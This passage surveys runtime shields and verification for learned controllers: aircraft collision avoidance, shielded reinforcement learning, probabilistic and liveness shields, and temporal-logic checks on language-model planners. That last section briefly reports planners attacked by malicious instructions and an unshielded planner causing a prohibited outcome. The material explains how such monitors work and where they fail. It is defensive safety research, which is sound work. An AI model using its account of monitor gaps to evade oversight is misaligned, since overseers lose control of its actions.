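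Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, an average of 17 ended in a collision, nearly all with a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder. When the altitudes converged, the average was 0.07. In 150 million such simulations, the fastest own aircraft to collide flew at 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

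Bak and Tran also used the method to prove safety. They showed that the rounded system is free of collisions when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and checked 3.7 million cases. It doesn't extend to the original networks, which may give different advisories for the exact state and the rounded one. To get the guarantee, an engineer has to build the rounding into the controller. The controller then behaves like a large lookup table again, but the network computes the entries on demand, so they don't have to be stored.

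An earlier analysis of Horizontal CAS, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu, bounded the networks' outputs on each cell and so needed no rounding. It took 227 hours of processor time for 74 million cells, even with both aircraft's speeds fixed. With the same speeds, the backward search on the larger ACAS Xu networks took about a minute. However, the cell bounds could account for sensor errors and for pilots who respond late or inexactly, possibilities that Bak and Tran excluded by assumption.

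Later comparisons of closed-loop tools include another related system, VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. As Sasaki and colleagues describe it, it consists of nine networks with three inputs each, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations, so the analysis has to cover every choice. The intruder still flies on a constant horizontal course.

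## Safety shields around a learned policy

At each step, a shield looks up the policy's chosen action in a table of safe actions and lets it through only if the table contains it. An algorithm computes the table beforehand from a model of the environment. The proof concerns only the table, so the shield requires no analysis of the network, which can be any size and can still be training. A proof about the network itself, such as the one Bak and Tran gave for ACAS Xu, no longer applies once the network is retrained.

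### From a safety model to a table of actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) adapted shields, which were proposed in 2015 for reactive systems in general, to reinforcement learning. Its running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each position for at least three seconds. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way nobody knows in advance, so the policy has to learn how to operate the valve to keep energy use low.

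The safety model leaves out the heater and consists of two automata. The first describes the water level in one-litre steps and how it can change within a second for each valve position. It must be a sound abstraction of the real tank. The second encodes the requirements, so it has to count the seconds since the valve last moved. Combining the two gives a game with 602 states in which the environment chooses the level, within the limits on the flows, and the controller chooses the valve position.

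The fixpoint computation for safety games then yields the winning region. Ordinary synthesis would pick a single winning strategy, but a shield allows every action that is certain to keep the game in the winning region. For the tank, this rules out opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and up to six litres could flow in, enough to fill the tank completely from 94 litres.

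Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is correct and interferes as little as possible. Correctness means that the policy always has at least one permitted action, and that every run meets the specification whatever the policy does, provided the real environment behaves as the model allows. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and all observations so far, the action leads to a violation with positive probability whatever the policy does afterwards. No correct shield built from the same model could therefore block less.

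The computation needed to build a shield grows with the size of the safety model, not with the size of the network or the number of details irrelevant to safety. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) say in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that current methods can handle billions of states, and they expect some practical systems to need many more.

### Masking actions or replacing them

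A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the policy choose any action and replaces it if it is not permitted. Both can enforce the same table of permitted actions, but they affect training differently.

With a pre-shield, every reward follows from an action the policy chose, so the learning rule needs no correction. However, the learning algorithm must accept the shield's list of allowed actions, usually as a mask over the actions. Several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept such a mask.

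A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, but it complicates the feedback. Suppose the policy chooses to open the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed. The next reward then results from the closed valve, so Alshiekh and colleagues credit it to the action that was carried out. They consider two ways to treat the blocked action. One is to penalize it, so the policy can learn not to open the valve at this level without ever flooding the tank. The other is to give it the same reward as the replacement, but then the policy never learns to avoid the blocked action, since choosing it does no harm while the shield is there. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training, because even with the penalty the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions.

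Replacing actions can also slow down exploration, since the policy does not try the actions it chose. To reduce this effect, the policy can rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If the shield rejects the first two actions and executes the third, the algorithm can update its estimates for all three in one step.

Existing convergence proofs still hold when a shield is added, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. In this combined MDP, choosing a blocked action has the same consequences as choosing its replacement. An algorithm that provably converges on every MDP therefore converges here too, under two conditions. First, the rule for choosing replacements may be random, but its probabilities must stay fixed, so the argument does not cover a shield that adapts during training. Second, the policy must be able to observe the shield's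 state, such as the number of seconds since the valve last moved. Otherwise, the same choice at the same water level would sometimes take effect and sometimes not, and the policy's observations would not distinguish the two cases. Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms have no convergence proof, with or without a shield.

### The experiments of 2018

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in small simulations. In one, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a 9-by-9 grid in a fixed order without hitting a wall. The shielded robot, which submitted rankings of three actions to its shield, never had an episode with negative reward and tended to learn faster than the unshielded robots. A larger penalty for crashing did not stop the unshielded robots from crashing.

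A second grid, 15 by 9 squares with a moving obstacle, gave the clearest comparison of ways to handle blocked actions. The robot that submitted three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the optimal path, while those that submitted one action or received penalties settled on worse paths. A penalty meant to help can therefore distort what a policy learns.

The remaining tests covered a car, the water tank and a version of Pac-Man. The car, which had eight distance sensors and a deep Q-network, learned to drive around a block. It was still crashing after 150 episodes without a shield, but it never crashed and learned faster when shielded. For the tank, both the shielded and unshielded policies reached the optimum, but the shielded ones did so much sooner. In a Pac-Man maze of 5 by 18 squares, the shielded player cleared the board from the first episode. Each shield took less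 than seven seconds to compute.

These results show what a shield does when its model is right. The grid-world models were exact, and all the environments were simple enough to describe by hand.

### Allowing a small risk

A classical shield blocks an action even if it can lead to a violation only with a tiny probability. On the hospital floor it forbids the corridor outright, although a single trip ends in a collision with a probability of just 0.02. A probabilistic shield works on an MDP and permits actions whose risk is below a threshold. The usual definition of the risk of an action a in a state s is

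risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′ in the remaining steps. The risk of an action thus depends on the most cautious behaviour afterwards, which need not be what the policy will do.

Könighofer and colleagues give a four-step example in which this goes wrong. At each step, the agent chooses between action A, which never fails, and action B, which fails with probability 0.1. The total probability of failure must not exceed 0.1. By the formula, B has a risk of exactly 0.1 at every step, because the agent could choose A from then on. The shield therefore permits B every time, but an agent that chooses B four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, more than three times the limit.

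A stricter rule would permit B only if the agent has not chosen it before. This keeps the total at 0.1, but Könighofer and colleagues object that such rules tend to be overcautious and hard to compute, and that they continue to count a risk after the agent has survived it. Forbidding B altogether would also work here, but in other models the same approach can leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist. Könighofer and colleagues prefer the permissive rule and acknowledge that the total can exceed the limit under it. In their simulation of a delivery drone in gusty wind, policies learned faster and earned higher rewards with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 than with a threshold of zero or with no shield.

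### Keeping the total risk within the limit

According to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), a probabilistic shield cannot keep both of the properties that Alshiekh and colleagues proved for the classical one. Heck, Macák and colleagues call a shield safe if every policy stays within the limit once the shield has corrected it, and permissive if it leaves unchanged every policy that already stays within the limit. For every limit strictly between zero and one, they construct a five-state MDP for which no shield is both safe and permissive.

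For a limit of 0.5 on the probability of failure, the MDP amounts to a coin toss followed by a choice between a harmless action and one that is certain to end in disaster. A policy that chooses the disastrous action after only one of the two outcomes fails with probability 0.5, which the limit allows, while a policy that chooses it after both always fails. If the coin lands heads and the policy chooses the disastrous action, whether the shield should block it depends on what the policy would have done after tails, which cannot be observed in the current run. Blocking the action may interfere with a policy that is within the limit, but a shield that permits the disastrous action after both heads and tails is not safe.

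Heck and colleagues therefore define two shields that make opposite assumptions about the branches that did not occur. The optimistic shield adds up the risk the policy has taken so far, weighting each step by the probability of reaching it, and blocks further risk that would push the sum over the limit. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let unsafe ones through. The pessimistic shield starts by assuming the worst that any policy could do and permits risky actions only after enough cautious ones. It is always safe, but it interferes with many safe policies.

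In the four-step example, suppose an agent wants to choose B every time. The optimistic shield permits the first B, which uses up the limit of 0.1. A second B would add 0.9 × 0.1 and raise the total risk to 0.19, so the shield replaces it and every later B with A, and the total stays at 0.1. The pessimistic shield replaces B with A in the first three steps and permits it in the fourth, because a B in the last step keeps the total risk within the limit.

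The optimistic shield fails if the agent randomises. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin at each step. In any single run, the weights shrink by at least half with every toss, so the sum never exceeds 0.05 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛) ≈ 0.094, and the shield never intervenes. The actual probability of failure is 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19. The sum is too low because it includes only the risk along one sequence of choices and leaves out the risk along all the others.

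Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, lie between the two extremes. A saturated shield is safe, but permitting any further policy would make it unsafe. For the coin-toss MDP, one saturated shield permits disaster after heads only and another after tails only. Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, they approach one step by step, starting from a shield that permits only the safest actions. Their algorithm takes a situation from a log, along with the policy's choice in that situation, and permits this pair if even the worst policy allowed by the enlarged shield stays within the limit. The algorithm can also run while the agent is operating, but it may update the shield only between episodes, because an update during an episode can let unsafe policies through even though each version of the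 shield is safe by itself.

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on four models with between 15 and about 87,000 states. The table gives their results for a delivery drone whose policy pursues reward regardless of safety. The limit on the probability of failure was 0.2.

| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.240 | 100% |
| classical | 0.000 | 21% |
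| fixed risk margin per action | 0.240 | 100% |
| built during operation | 0.160 | 54% |
| built from a log | 0.200 | 66% |
| built from a log, without memory of the run | 0.054 | 24% |

The fixed-margin shield follows earlier practice and lets each action exceed the lowest available risk by a set amount. Here it blocked nothing, so the drone broke the limit. The new shields are not always better. For a drone that chose its actions at random, the shield built from a log permitted the same 72 percent of actions as the classical one. In the larger drone model, the fixed-margin shield happened to stay within the 0.2 limit while permitting more actions than the new shields. Even the slowest shield handled about 700 queries per second, so speed is not an obstacle.

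Another way around the coin-toss problem is to have the policy set in advance how safe it must be from each possible next state. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) adds a safety level to the state, which is the probability with which the policy must avoid a violation from now on. At each step, the policy outputs probabilities for its actions and a new safety level for every possible next state. The shield accepts this output if the average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at least the current level, and if, for each next state, some policy can meet the new level.

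In the four-step example, the agent starts with a debt of 0.9. If it chooses B, it survives with probability 0.9, and the new debt x must satisfy 0.9x ≥ 0.9, so x is 1 and the agent must choose A from then on. If it chooses A first, the debt remains 0.9 and it can use B later. If it tosses a fair coin between them, the debts must satisfy 0.5x_A + 0.45x_B ≥ 0.9, for example with a debt of 1 after A and 0.889 after B. Because this condition applies to all branches together, the agent cannot take the full risk on every branch, as it could under the optimistic shield. In the coin-toss MDP, the policy would have to fix before the toss which side it will take the risk on.

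Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield accepts is safe, including the intermediate policies during training, and that the best accepted policy earns as much reward as the best safe policy. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which concerns shields that receive only the policy's choices along the current run. The theorems also cover nested requirements. In one that the researchers tested, the system must, with probability at least 0.9, never enter a state from which it could stay safe forever with probability below 0.6. An engineer might want a human to take over in such states.

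They tested the method on a media-streaming buffer, a grid with bombs and two versions of Pac-Man, the larger with more than 100,000 states. They report reward curves for two levels of strictness, averaged over three to five training runs, but do not compare the method with other shields. Both this method and that of Heck and colleagues require the transition probabilities of at least the safety-relevant part of the MDP.

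### The cost of running and building a shield

A shield can be slow if the environment has real-valued states, because a solver must evaluate a set of formulas at every step instead of looking up the action in a table. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in Particle World, a simulation in which an agent moves across a plane to a target and avoids obstacles. They trained more than 250 networks and selected the five best, which reached the target in about 95 percent of trials and did not collide in 100 random trials. A verifier still found inputs for which each of the five would act unsafely, and in a further test the networks collided in 0.2 to 0.6 percent of cases. A shield eliminated the collisions but made the agent 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed at most 11 percent of the actions.

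One method switches the shield off wherever a verifier has proved the network safe. It first uses sampling to divide the input space into regions that seem safe and regions that contain a counterexample. The verifier Marabou then checks the seemingly safe regions and reclassifies any in which it finds a counterexample as unsafe. This leaves around 60,000 small unsafe regions, too many to search at every step, so a clustering algorithm merges them into fewer, larger ones. The merged regions can include some safe inputs, which makes the shield run more often than necessary but does not weaken the guarantee. At run time, the system calls the shield only if the current input lies in an unsafe region.

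In Particle World, the shield then ran in 29 to 45 percent of steps, and the slowdown fell to a factor of 13 to 22. Verification took about two hours per network and was done once, before deployment. On the second benchmark, a robot that navigates without a map, the slowdown fell from a factor of about 4.5 to between 1.5 and 3.6. Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier there to save time, so only the sampling method's statistical evidence supports the safe regions. The approach also has the same limits as network verification, in that it suits requirements that a single decision can violate and needs a new proof when the network is retrained.

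Building a shield takes expertise that many machine-learning engineers lack. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present a Python library for Tempest, to their knowledge the only tool that synthesises shields for probabilistic environments. The user supplies a safety property, a threshold, a model written in the language of the model checker PRISM, and a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. Tempest computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. The library then wraps the training environment in a pre-shield or a post-shield. For a family of grid worlds, the library generates the model automatically, and the user doesn't need to write the function.

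Pranger and Könighofer demonstrate the tool on two such grids, with five training runs per setting. In the first, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava, and each tile makes it slide with probability 0.1. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times, while the unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training. In the second, an adversary patrols the grid. The shield, whose threshold is zero, assumes the adversary may do anything. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal and avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary.

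Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the chosen threshold. For a threshold of zero, this guarantee covers the whole run. For a positive threshold, it covers only each action separately, because Tempest uses the risk formula given earlier and would permit B at all four steps of the example. Tempest also has to list every state of the model individually, which limits it to small models. Pranger and Könighofer plan to remove this limit with symbolic methods, and they regard writing the model as the main remaining difficulty for users.

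### When the model is wrong

The main objection to shields is that their guarantee, like any proof about a game graph, holds only for the model. If the model omits a transition that the real system can make, a larger network or longer training does not compensate, because neither changes the shield's table of allowed actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues concede the point but argue that it is unavoidable, since preventing unsafe actions requires at least approximate knowledge of which actions are unsafe. This limited argument is convincing, because an agent without any prior knowledge can discover that an action is harmful only by trying it, which a shield is supposed to prevent. They add that the model can be much simpler than the environment. The tank's model omits energy and specifies only ranges for the flows, so it remains correct when the exact flows are unknown, as long as the ranges are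 wide enough.

Even with this reply, the engineer still has to know how wide to make the ranges. Wider ranges make the model more likely to be correct, but they also shrink the winning region. Könighofer and colleagues accordingly do not claim protection from a hazard that the model treats as harmless, or from a camera that mislabels an object. Controllers that depend on cameras need separate methods.

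A shield can also stop protecting the system once the environment does something the model rules out. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, such behaviour leads to a state that counts as won forever. This is reasonable for solving the game, because the controller should not have to guard against moves that are impossible in the model. But a shield that follows the construction literally will permit every action from then on. If a burst pipe once raises the water level by three litres in a second, the tank loses its protection just when something has gone wrong. An engineer can instead treat this event as an alarm and switch to a fixed fallback, such as closing the valve. Tempest has a fallback for the related case where no action in a state is below the risk threshold. Its pre-shield then permits the actions with the lowest risk.

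### Language models as planners

Some robots now take their plans from a language model, which writes the next step as text or as a function call. A shield cannot look up free text in a table, so the actions, the state of the world and the rules must first be represented as symbols.

If the planner writes "go through the back passage", the system has to identify this as the action "take the corridor" before a shield can check it. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), by Yang and colleagues, describes an early design that has GPT-4 generate one action at a time and matches each to a list of actions available to the robot. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a similar step for function calls. Software puts each call into a standard form before the shield checks it, so that two ways of writing the same call get the same verdict.

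The state must be a set of true-or-false facts, such as "the stove is on", which the shield has to keep up to date as the robot acts. People usually write the rules in English, so they must be translated into formulas. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a system in which developers use a special-purpose language to write rules about the order of events. Software translates these rules into first-order logic, and Agent-C enforces them while the language model generates its output. The paper reports 100 percent conformance on several benchmarks. It also reports that a language model can draft the rules from an English policy. This saves work, but the model may mistranslate a rule. The shield would then enforce the wrong rule, and checking conformance with the formal rules would not reveal the mistake.

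Agent-C resembles a pre-shield because it restricts what the model can generate. The safety chip of Yang and colleagues is more like a post-shield, but after removing an unsafe action, it reports which rule the action would have broken and lets the language model propose the replacement. Yang and colleagues compared it with a planner that had no safety rules and with one that received the rules only as English text in its prompt, where compliance depends entirely on the language model's reasoning. *LogicGuard* (2025) also uses temporal logic to criticise a language model's plans, in simulated household tasks and in Minecraft, and describes its method as a first step.

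Many of these systems check rules one action at a time without solving a game. Such a check would let the hospital robot into the corridor, because entering it breaks no rule, even though a collision may then be unavoidable. Finding this out requires solving the game. *ProbGuard* (2025) raises the same issue about AgentSpec, an earlier framework that checks safety only after each action of the language model. ProbGuard instead groups situations into abstract states and estimates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe one, such as being away from a lit stove for too long. Without monitoring, its test agent, a simulated household robot with GPT-4o mini as planner, violated safety in about 41 percent of tasks. ProbGuard's prediction looks further ahead than a check of single actions, but it is an estimate, whereas the winning region covers every behaviour in the model.

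Complete shields around language models have so far been measured only in small experiments. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification* tested a planner based on Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, including some tests in which malicious instructions attacked the planner. Even without an attack, the planner caused the prohibited outcome in one of 12 unshielded episodes, and it never did so with the shield. To isolate the effect of the shield, a second experiment replaced the language model with a fixed program that ignored the rules. In a simulated medical evacuation, this program needed a median of two extra function calls and one extra round of planning to obey the shield.

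## Enforcing progress and performance at run time

A safety shield lets the hospital robot wait at v1 forever. A shield that enforces deliveries has to overrule the policy at some point, but the requirement doesn't specify when.

### Why safety shields do not extend to liveness

Suppose for now that the cart stays out of the hall and the corridor is closed. The robot then has two states, v1 and v2. At v1 it can wait, staying at v1, or enter the hall, v2, from which it always returns to v1. It must cross the hall infinitely often, but it may wait any finite number of times before each crossing. Only waiting forever violates the requirement, so no finite record of the robot's behaviour can show a violation.

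A safety game always has a most permissive winning strategy, which a safety shield enforces. This game has none, even if the list of permitted actions can depend on the whole history. The list would have to permit every winning strategy. For every number n, waiting n times before each crossing is a winning strategy, so the list must permit any number of waits in a row. It therefore also permits waiting forever, which loses. A limit of n waits in a row would guarantee the crossings, but whatever n is, it would also block the harmless policy that waits n + 1 times before each crossing.

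The difficulty goes away if we consider only memoryless strategies. *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) cites an earlier proof that a most permissive strategy then exists for parity games. This is little help to a shield, because the only memoryless winning strategy in the example enters the hall at every opportunity. A shield that only has to allow this strategy could forbid waiting altogether.

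### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, describe winning strategies by conditions on the infinite play instead of a list of permitted actions. A strategy template marks some of the controller's edges in three ways:

- The play never takes an unsafe edge.
- The play takes a co-live edge only finitely often.
- A live group is a set of edges. If the play visits the starting vertices of the group infinitely often, it also takes edges of the group infinitely often.

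A template is winning if every strategy that meets its conditions wins. In the two-state example, a single live group containing the edge from v1 to v2 is enough to make the template winning. It allows any finite number of waits but rules out waiting forever. Co-live edges express requirements such as "eventually stay out of the isolation ward", which still allow the robot to enter the ward a few times.

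On the full hospital floor, the robot can keep delivering only if the cart moves at random, and even then only with probability one. Phalakarn and colleagues extended templates to games with random moves to cover such cases. With this extension, the template for the floor consists of one unsafe edge from v1 into the corridor and the same live group as before.

To compute a template for visiting a target set infinitely often, the algorithm first solves the Büchi game and marks the controller's edges out of the winning region as unsafe. It then works backwards from the target within that region, finding the set A of vertices from which every play reaches the target and the set B of controller vertices with an edge into A. The edges from B to A form a live group. The algorithm then treats A and B together as the new target and repeats this step until it has covered the winning region, so each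 live group leads one layer closer to the original target.

Parity games, where the largest priority that recurs forever decides the winner, need a recursive version of this procedure. If the largest priority in the graph is even, the algorithm adds live groups that lead towards it. If it is odd, the algorithm looks for a part of the graph where the controller can win without that priority, adds live groups that lead into that part, and marks the edges out of that part as co-live. The worst-case running time is the same as for Zielonka's algorithm, a standard method that yields only one strategy.

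The result always leaves the controller a way to proceed, because every vertex keeps an edge that is neither unsafe nor co-live, and every starting vertex of a live group keeps such an edge within the group. A template still leaves out some winning strategies. For example, the controller may first try a move that gives the environment a chance to reach the target, and make progress itself only if the environment does not reach it. If the environment reaches the target every time, the play is winning, but the template forbids it because it never uses the live group.

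Templates trade completeness for flexibility, since one can usually add a requirement by merging its template with the existing one. Merging cannot always work, because solving a game with even two parity conditions is NP-complete. Sometimes the marks conflict and the solver has to start again. Anand and colleagues nevertheless obtained the full winning region in every one of more than 1,400 benchmark games.

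### Adjusting a policy's probabilities

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, use templates to build a post-shield for learned policies that choose their actions at random, as many policies from reinforcement learning do. STARs stands for "strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields". The shield leaves the network as it is and changes only the probabilities it outputs. If the policy gives action a the probability μ(a), the shield replaces it with a weight:

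- 0 if a is unsafe;
- μ(a) − γ·n if a is co-live and the robot has already taken it n times from this state;
- μ(a) + γ·k if a belongs to a live group and the robot has visited the group's starting states k times since it last took an action from the group;
- μ(a) otherwise.

The shield sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. It then removes every action whose probability is at most a small threshold θ, rescales again and samples an action. The parameter γ determines how quickly the shield moves the policy towards the requirement.

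Suppose the hospital robot's policy at v1 waits with probability 0.8 and enters the hall and the corridor with probability 0.1 each. Let γ be 0.1 and θ be 0.05. The shield removes the corridor, so at first the robot enters the hall with probability 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. After k waits in a row, this probability is (0.1 + 0.1k)/(0.9 + 0.1k). It reaches one half after seven waits. After 151 waits the probability of waiting falls to θ, and the robot must enter the hall. With γ = 1 this happens after 16 waits.

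Without the threshold θ, the robot could still wait forever, although only with probability zero. The threshold rules out even this run. Similarly, co-live actions disappear because no probability exceeds one, so the weight of such an action can no longer be positive after 1/γ uses.

Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy always follows the template, so it meets the requirement from any state in the winning region. It does so in every run if the template comes from a game that models chance as an adversary, and with probability one if the game models chance as random. The proof assumes that the policy gives every action a positive probability before shielding. Otherwise, the shield might remove the only action the policy would take. If a policy doesn't meet this assumption, one can first add a small amount to each action's probability.

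An operator can change γ while the robot is running, for example to raise it when the battery is low and the requirement is to reach a charger. The operator can also add a new requirement, provided the robot can still meet every requirement from its current state. If a motor fails permanently, the shield marks the actions that need it as unsafe and resolves any conflicts this creates.

### How much reward the shield costs

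A shield that enforces liveness sometimes makes the policy choose actions that yield less reward. Anand and colleagues show that this loss can be made arbitrarily small, under conditions that depend on how the reward is added up.

For discounted reward, where later rewards count for less, the condition is that the winning region contains every state. The proof relies on the fact that, for any length and any ε > 0, one can choose γ and θ small enough that every history of that length that can still be continued to meet the requirement loses at most ε of its probability. Since discounting makes late rewards negligible, the loss in total reward can also be made arbitrarily small.

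Average reward over an infinite run also depends on what happens late in the run, so it needs a second condition. The system must form a good end component, which roughly means that the robot can get from any state to any other and the largest priority among these states is even. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step it waits and nothing during a crossing, which takes two steps. If the shield forces one crossing per thousand steps, the average falls by 0.2 percent. But if a door locks behind the robot after its first crossing and it can never return to v1, the robot loses all later reward, however small γ is.

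The hospital floor fails the first condition because the corridor lies outside the winning region. Anand and colleagues suggest training the policy with a safety shield that keeps it inside the region. The theorem then applies, but the baseline for its reward comparison is a policy already confined to the region. If the corridor was the quickest route, the policy still loses the reward it would have gained by using it.

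In a good end component, a policy that gives every action a positive probability meets the requirement with probability one even without a shield. Anand and colleagues acknowledge this but note that such a policy may reach the target extremely rarely. Where the theorem on average reward applies, the practical benefit of the shield is therefore more frequent visits to the target.

They also prove a bound on this frequency for templates that hold in every run. With suitable parameters, the robot visits states of even priority at least once every |Q| steps on average, where |Q| is the number of states. This bound is useful for a grid of 100 cells but weak for a system with two million states. High frequency and low loss of reward also require opposite changes to γ, so the two theorems do not guarantee both at once.

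### Tests on grids, in a kitchen and with a lunar lander

Anand and colleagues measured this trade-off on 383 random square grids, 5 to 13 cells wide. They trained a robot to maximise its average reward and then required it to keep visiting a region it had not learned about. They ran each robot for 100,000 steps. As γ rose from 0.001 to 1, the robots visited the region more often and their average reward fell. The fall was steeper in the 189 grids where the region was far from the reward than in the 194 where it was close.

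The experiments compared STARs with a simple baseline that adds some probability to every action. The baseline makes the robot wander, so it also reaches the region eventually. At a similar average reward, STARs produced far more visits, and the baseline's visits were never frequent. This supports directing the extra probability at particular actions, although the baseline is a weak competitor. The closest earlier tool was not publicly available.

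To test larger graphs, they used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents cook together in a kitchen. The shield had to make the agents repeatedly produce soups that met an additional recipe requirement. The graphs had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states. Computing the shield took up to about an hour, but this is done only once, before deployment. They built the graphs by listing every state, and they suspect that merging similar states would allow much larger graphs.

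The third test used LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft whose eight-dimensional continuous state cannot be represented by a finite graph. A policy learned to land the spacecraft safely anywhere, and the shield had to make it land on a randomly placed helipad. To build the shield, Anand and colleagues divided the x and y coordinates into a grid of 60 by 60 cells and assumed that each action moves the lander by one cell.

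| Shield | Landings on the helipad, out of 200 starts | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The grid ignores speed, tilt and momentum, so no theorem covers these results, and the 87 percent depends on a good choice of γ. The results still show that a crude map can guide a policy already able to fly the lander. The safety shield encoded where the lander must not touch down but did nothing to bring it closer to the pad, which may explain why its successful landings took longest.

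### Which model the method needs

Unlike the probabilistic shields for safety, STARs requires only the system's transition graph, not its probabilities, because whether the robot can win with probability one depends only on which transitions are possible. On the hospital floor, the template is the same whether the cart blocks the hall with probability 0.9 or 0.99, although the probability affects how long a delivery takes.

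The graph must be correct, and abstraction makes this harder to ensure for liveness than for safety. The extra edges of a sound abstraction only make a safety shield more restrictive, but a proof that the robot delivers with probability one may depend on the edge from v2 back to v1. If that edge exists only because the abstraction's cells are coarse, and the real cart has parked in the hall permanently, the proof is wrong. Treating every uncertain edge as a choice of the environment restores soundness, but the environment can then use spurious loops to block progress, as it could for the robot that moved 0.1 metres per step.

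*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the work, leaves open the difficult problem of finding an abstraction that supports both safety and liveness and still allows a bound on how much the shield interferes. Safety requires the abstraction to include every real behaviour, while liveness requires it to include only real behaviours. The problem matters because most robots, like the lander, have continuous states.

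### Templates for energy and average cost

Some requirements concern amounts. In an energy game, every edge has a whole-number weight, positive for charging and negative for consumption, and the battery level must never fall below zero. In a mean-payoff game, the long-run average weight must be at least zero. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Strategy Templates*, compute for each edge e from u to v the smallest battery level at which the controller can take e and still win:

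need(e) = max(0, need(v) − w(e)).

Here w(e) is the weight of the edge, and need(v) is the smallest need among the edges out of v if the controller chooses the move at v, or the largest if the environment does. The algorithm starts every value at zero and raises the values until they stop changing. If a value exceeds the number of vertices times the largest weight, no battery is big enough, and the algorithm sets that value to infinity. The running time is proportional to the product of the number of vertices, the number of edges and the largest weight.

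At run time, the controller may take any edge whose need is at most the current battery level. Suppose waiting at v1 adds one unit of charge, entering the hall uses three, and being blocked there uses none. The need is then 0 for waiting and 3 for the hall, so a robot with two units left must wait. A learned component can choose among the permitted edges. In one example, a perception module estimates how likely each move is to succeed among people in a factory, and the robot takes the permitted move with the highest estimate.

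For energy games, these templates include every winning strategy. An empty battery is a violation that can be seen in a finite run, so the obstacle to liveness shields does not arise. For mean-payoff games, the templates include only the winning strategies with finite memory. A strategy with infinite memory can win even if the total payoff falls forever, as long as it falls slowly enough for the average to tend to zero.

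Combining energy with progress is harder. Two quantitative templates cannot simply be merged, because meeting both conditions can require infinite memory. When Anand and colleagues combine an energy template with a template for a temporal requirement, they replace the live groups and keep only unsafe and co-live edges. This suits requirements such as eventually staying in a region. But the hospital robot must keep delivering and never run out of battery, and for that requirement the combined template may contain few strategies or none.

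They tested the combination on 245 games, each with the added requirement of eventually avoiding a random set of vertices. Depending on the size of the set, the algorithm missed part of the winning region in 10 to 30 of the games. In the most complex games, it was about 10,000 times faster than repeated solving when requirements arrived one at a time. The experiments tested only the game solver, without a learned policy.

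### Quantitative shields

An earlier approach expresses poor performance as a number to minimise. In *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers Through Quantitative Games*, Avni, Bloem and colleagues (2019) place a shield between a learned controller and the plant. At each step, the shield reads the controller's command and may change it before passing it on. Two weighted automata, finite machines that assign a number to each step of a run, measure how well the plant performs and how much the shield interferes.

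The shield is an optimal strategy in a stochastic game played on an abstract model of the plant, with the controller as the opponent. Since the controller is a black box, the game allows it to issue any command. The plant's uncertain behaviour is modelled as random. The shield achieves the best trade-off between performance and interference against the worst possible controller. The guarantee therefore holds however the controller was trained, but it depends on the model and on the relative weight given to performance and interference.

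The two-state robot shows how much this weight can matter. Suppose each wait costs 1, each override costs c, and the policy always chooses to wait. Without interference, the average cost per step is 1. If the shield sends the robot across whenever it is at v1, it overrides the policy once every two steps, for an average cost of c/2. With c = 1, this is less than the cost of waiting, so the optimal shield keeps the robot delivering. With c = 5, the average is 2.5. Letting the robot wait w times before each override gives an average of (w + 5)/(w + 2), which is still more than 1, so the optimal shield lets the robot wait forever. If progress matters only through costs, the engineer has to set them so that neglecting progress never has the lower average cost.

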